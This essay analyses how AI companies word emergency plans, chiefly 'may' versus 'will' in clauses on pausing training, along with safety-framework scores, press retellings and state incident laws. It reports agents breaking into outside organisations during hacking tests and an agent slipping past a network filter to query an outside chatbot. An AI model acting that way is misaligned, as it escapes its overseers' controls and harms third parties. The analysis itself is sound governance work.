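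*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a general template that China issued as guidelines in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out responses from prevention to reconstruction. A working plan also needs details such as who is on duty, which alarms count and which machines to switch off first. Companies have good reason to hide these details from thieves and, if the plan is for an AI system that resists control, from their own models.

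Many of these plans may still be at an early stage. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. They ranked developing shared incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on companies' published safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria, one of which was escalation procedures for emergencies. The chipmaker Nvidia, which also develops models, received 75% on this criterion because it commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the Emirati company G42 each received 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere received 10% or less.

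Most of the companies explain more clearly how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, and Meta and Microsoft scored 75%. But the researchers rated only published text, so a low score on escalation may just mean that a company keeps its plan private. They also suggest that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

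In the version they scored, Anthropic committed to developing procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access. Readers can easily mistake this commitment to prepare for a commitment to pause training.

### One clause, five readings

A company's plan might include the line "If model weights may have been stolen, the incident lead may suspend training." Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the system. Suspending training could stop an intruder from copying newer versions and give engineers time to find out what happened, though it would not recover any weights already stolen.

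The word "may" has two meanings here. In the first half it expresses uncertainty, which makes the trigger very loose, because any alarm could mean that weights have been stolen. In the second half it gives the incident lead the authority to stop training.

A journalist who obtained the plan could report that the company had decided to stop training after a theft. If the company published the line, people worried about AI risk could take it as a promise and feel cheated if training continued after a theft. An investor might read the opening words as a forecast that thieves will succeed, although any company with something worth stealing should plan for theft.

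A regulator might read the line as a guarantee that the company would notice a theft and stop training in time to limit the damage. It guarantees neither, and the company might learn of the theft only months later, from a stranger. A new incident lead might read it as an order to suspend training at every alarm.

She could also make the opposite mistake. At 3 a.m., an employee who has never stopped an expensive training run might read "may" as "may, if the chief executive agrees" and wait until morning. If the planners meant her to act on her own authority, the delay could give the thief several more hours.

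### From "may" to "will"

If the planners change the second "may" to "will", readers can correctly take the line as an order. They can also correctly take it as a decision if the company's leaders have approved the plan, and as a promise if the leaders have published it. The line is still not a forecast of theft or a guarantee that stopping will help.

The table suggests how different readers might misread each version. These are guesses based on what each reader has at stake.

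| Reader | Possible misreading of "may suspend" | Possible misreading of "will suspend" |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The lead has to suspend training, or has to ask first | A senior manager can still waive the rule |
| Regulators | The company has a duty to suspend training | Training will stop in time to limit the damage |
| Rivals | The company would never really stop | A theft would put the company out of the race for months |
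| The press | The company has decided to stop after a theft | The company expects a theft soon |

The trigger is also too loose for "will". Suppose the company has 50 alarms a year, of which one is a real theft, and each suspension lasts two days. Following "will" literally would stop training for 100 days a year. If a suspension does 1 unit of harm and prevents 20 units when the theft is real, the lead should suspend training only when the chance of a real theft is above 5%. The average alarm has a 2% chance, so she should continue training through most alarms and suspend it only for the ones that look most like a real theft.

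If engineers had to stop work at every alarm, they would soon find reasons to rule out a theft of the weights, even when one had happened. A saboteur who knew the rule could also halt training by faking a theft. A company that wants to write that it "will" stop work therefore needs a narrower trigger, such as evidence that someone outside has copied the weights.

Some companies have instead made their wording less binding. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025. In February, xAI generally wrote what it "would" do and committed to notifying law enforcement immediately. By August, it had switched to "may" throughout, including for notifying law enforcement. Google DeepMind first wrote that it will update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, and later that it may do so if it thinks this necessary. The researchers found no clear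 justification for these changes. Anyone who remembered the older versions could easily have kept relying on commitments the companies had dropped.

### What Axios reported, and what others made of it

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The headline, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), is more dramatic than the article justifies. "Plot" suggests a conspiracy, but the article describes companies testing worst cases and, above all, trying to educate members of Congress. They want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Much of this is preparation for lobbying, and the article describes no procedure for containing a dangerous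 model.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's answer reasonably corrects the impression that these scenarios are forecasts.

But Curi also reports that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and that many insiders expect one within six to twelve months. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, which described how its exercises treat the scenarios rather than what its staff believe. A reader who inferred from the exercises that insiders expect a disaster would be right about many of them, but the exercises are weak evidence, because large companies hold such exercises whether or not they expect a disaster. The insiders' statements to Axios are better evidence, though the article doesn't name them or give their number, and some may want to argue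 for regulation or for the power of their own products.

The planners also assumed that the Democrats would gain strength in the November elections and move quickly to shut down AI. An exercise about a political backlash needs some assumption about who will be in power. Someone who saw only the exercise papers could mistake this assumption for the companies' election forecast.

Other outlets soon used firmer words for the scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* described the companies as "building contingency plans". Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Top AI Firms Planning for Response to Public Revolt* (2026) said they were "preparing plans" for a social and political revolt. Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Cum se pregătesc Anthropic, OpenAI și alte companii pentru posibile consecințe catastrofale* called the scenarios action plans. Bulgarian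 outlet Fakti.bg's *AI companies are preparing for a possible catastrophic crisis* added that developers were preparing a technical response, which Axios had not described.

Wilkins's (2026) *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* gave the firmest version, reporting that executives were starting to work on "standard operating procedures" for a massive revolt. Staff follow a standard operating procedure every time, so a reader could conclude that the companies had already decided what they would do. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* softened the report, saying that some researchers and executives consider a major incident "a serious possibility", whereas Axios had written that many think one is inevitable.

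All six retellings kept OpenAI's explanation in some form, so repeating a disclaimer did not stop writers from describing the exercises in firmer terms. But six articles are too few to show how often this happens, and they don't show what readers believed. "Contingency plans" is also a fair description of much of what Axios reported.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies' plans can be partly checked against what they did in 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Sputnik later described this as a slowdown in OpenAI's model development, which makes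 a short pause in one kind of training sound more general.

OpenAI ordered a much broader pause in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

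Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

No published rule clearly required any of these pauses. The closest is in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company had to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level of capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues noted that OpenAI had described its security measures in detail for the level below, but not for this one. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the Critical level, and that it had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls.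 This looks like OpenAI acting early on a written rule, though it did not formally place Astra at that level until 1 September. The later pauses followed incidents, which the rule does not mention.

Anthropic had even less of a written obligation, because its remaining promises to delay applied only past a threshold it had not yet reported crossing. Either company may have had an internal plan that required a pause, but outsiders cannot check.

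Someone who had read "may pause" as "won't pause" would therefore have been wrong about both companies. The companies lost training time that they could not recover, so the pauses are better evidence of willingness to stop than any sentence in a framework. However, they show only that the companies would stop for some weeks after embarrassing incidents, not that either would stop for a year or over a danger that nobody outside knew about. Either company may also have considered pausing after other incidents and carried on, and the public might never hear of those.

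The drawback of an optional pause is that the company also chooses when to end it. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It did not publish testable conditions for restarting, which would at least have let critics check whether the company had met them.

### Where the law makes a plan binding

In California, a company that writes "will" in its published framework can break the law by not following through. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. Large developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using very large amounts of computing power. Their frameworks must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State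 Senate, 2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, imposes almost the same duty but requires the description to be "in detail".

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

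The European Union's code of practice is voluntary. But Zhang and colleagues explain that companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and that those that don't sign must show this in some other way. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
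| Status | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None of its own, but the AI Act allows fines |

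The wording of the invented clause matters. If a company in California published "the incident lead will suspend training" and she did not suspend it, the state's attorney general, who enforces the law according to Morrison Foerster (2025), could seek a penalty. If the company published "may" instead of "will", it would comply whether or not she suspended training. An internal plan that the company never publishes seems to fall outside the duty. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

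The two states also define the incidents narrowly. Under both laws, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that lost its most dangerous model to a thief might have nothing to report until someone used it to do serious harm. Under the EU code, the company would probably have five days to report the theft as a cybersecurity breach.

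Requiring companies to do what they write gives them a reason to write weaker commitments. A developer that fears a penalty can replace "will" with "may" and then have less to comply with. The penalty is small, since a company with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Such a company would probably worry more about the embarrassment of being caught breaking the law.

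Both states require a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would have forced xAI and Google DeepMind to explain changes like those they made in 2025. But a company could weaken a clause, have an incident two days later and not publish the change until the following month. Neither state's law makes clear whether the company could rely on the new wording before publishing it.

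The laws also bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could face legal trouble if its spokesperson told reporters that training "will stop" after a theft, knowing that the plan left this decision to the incident lead. Checking the plans against real incidents will be harder, because both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

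### Clearer ways to word a plan

Planners could mark each step in a plan as automatic, an option, a default or a commitment. A default is what happens unless someone decides otherwise and records a reason. The line about stolen weights might then become four steps:

- Automatic: if an unusually large transfer of weights begins, the system cuts the connection.
- Option: the incident lead can stop any training run on her own authority.
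- Default: if the security team thinks that an outsider has probably copied weights, the incident lead stops training within an hour, unless she records why not. Only the chief executive can overrule her, and only in writing.
- Commitment: the company will tell the government within two days of confirming a theft.

This version is longer, but it prevents several of the misreadings. The incident lead knows that she can act at any hour without permission. A regulator can see that the company has promised a report but kept the option to continue training. To discourage readers from treating the plan as a guarantee, the company could add how long its staff took to stop training in the last drill.

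Naming the person who decides takes little effort, but many companies avoid it. Stelling and colleagues scored nine of the twelve frameworks at 25% or less on stating who is responsible for which risks. Google DeepMind used to name three councils that might review its decisions, but replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function". A company that doesn't want to publish names can publish job titles, including that of a deputy who takes over when the first person is unavailable or under suspicion.

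Companies could also publish changes before they take effect, with the old and new wording side by side and a reason for each change. They would sometimes need an exception for urgent repairs, for example if an attacker had learned how to exploit a step. Anthropic published extensive reasons for its revision in February, so the many critics who disagreed could at least see its reasoning.

One objection to such labels is that a company could mark every step in its plan as an option, take none of them during an incident and still say that it had followed the plan. The state laws may encourage this, because they require companies to describe their approach to incidents but don't set a minimum number of firm commitments.

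Labels make it easier to see when a company is avoiding commitments, though they can't prevent it. A company can already avoid them by writing "may" forty times, and a reader has to go through the whole document to notice. If the first page lists forty options and no commitments, journalists and lawmakers can ask why. Defaults are also harder to abuse than options, because an incident lead who departs from one has to record her reason at the time, and a board member or an auditor can later judge whether it was a good one. Lawmakers who want more than that would have to require particular commitments.

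A label doesn't remove every obligation either. If a developer knows that a bank using its model is counting on a warning after a theft, the developer may owe the bank that warning even if the plan marks it as optional. Under Scanlon's principle about false expectations, the developer should at least tell the bank beforehand not to count on the warning.

If every step were marked as a commitment, staff would look for reasons to say that the trigger had not occurred, as with the 50 alarms. Firm commitments work best for steps that would be right in nearly every incident and that the company can carry out alone, such as preserving records and telling the government. Whether to suspend training depends more on the circumstances, so a default suits that decision better.

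Companies should also put the condition in the sentence itself, because anyone quoting the plan will probably leave out a label in the margin. "The incident lead can stop training if she thinks it necessary" is clumsier than "training stops", but a reporter who quotes the whole sentence will also quote the condition.
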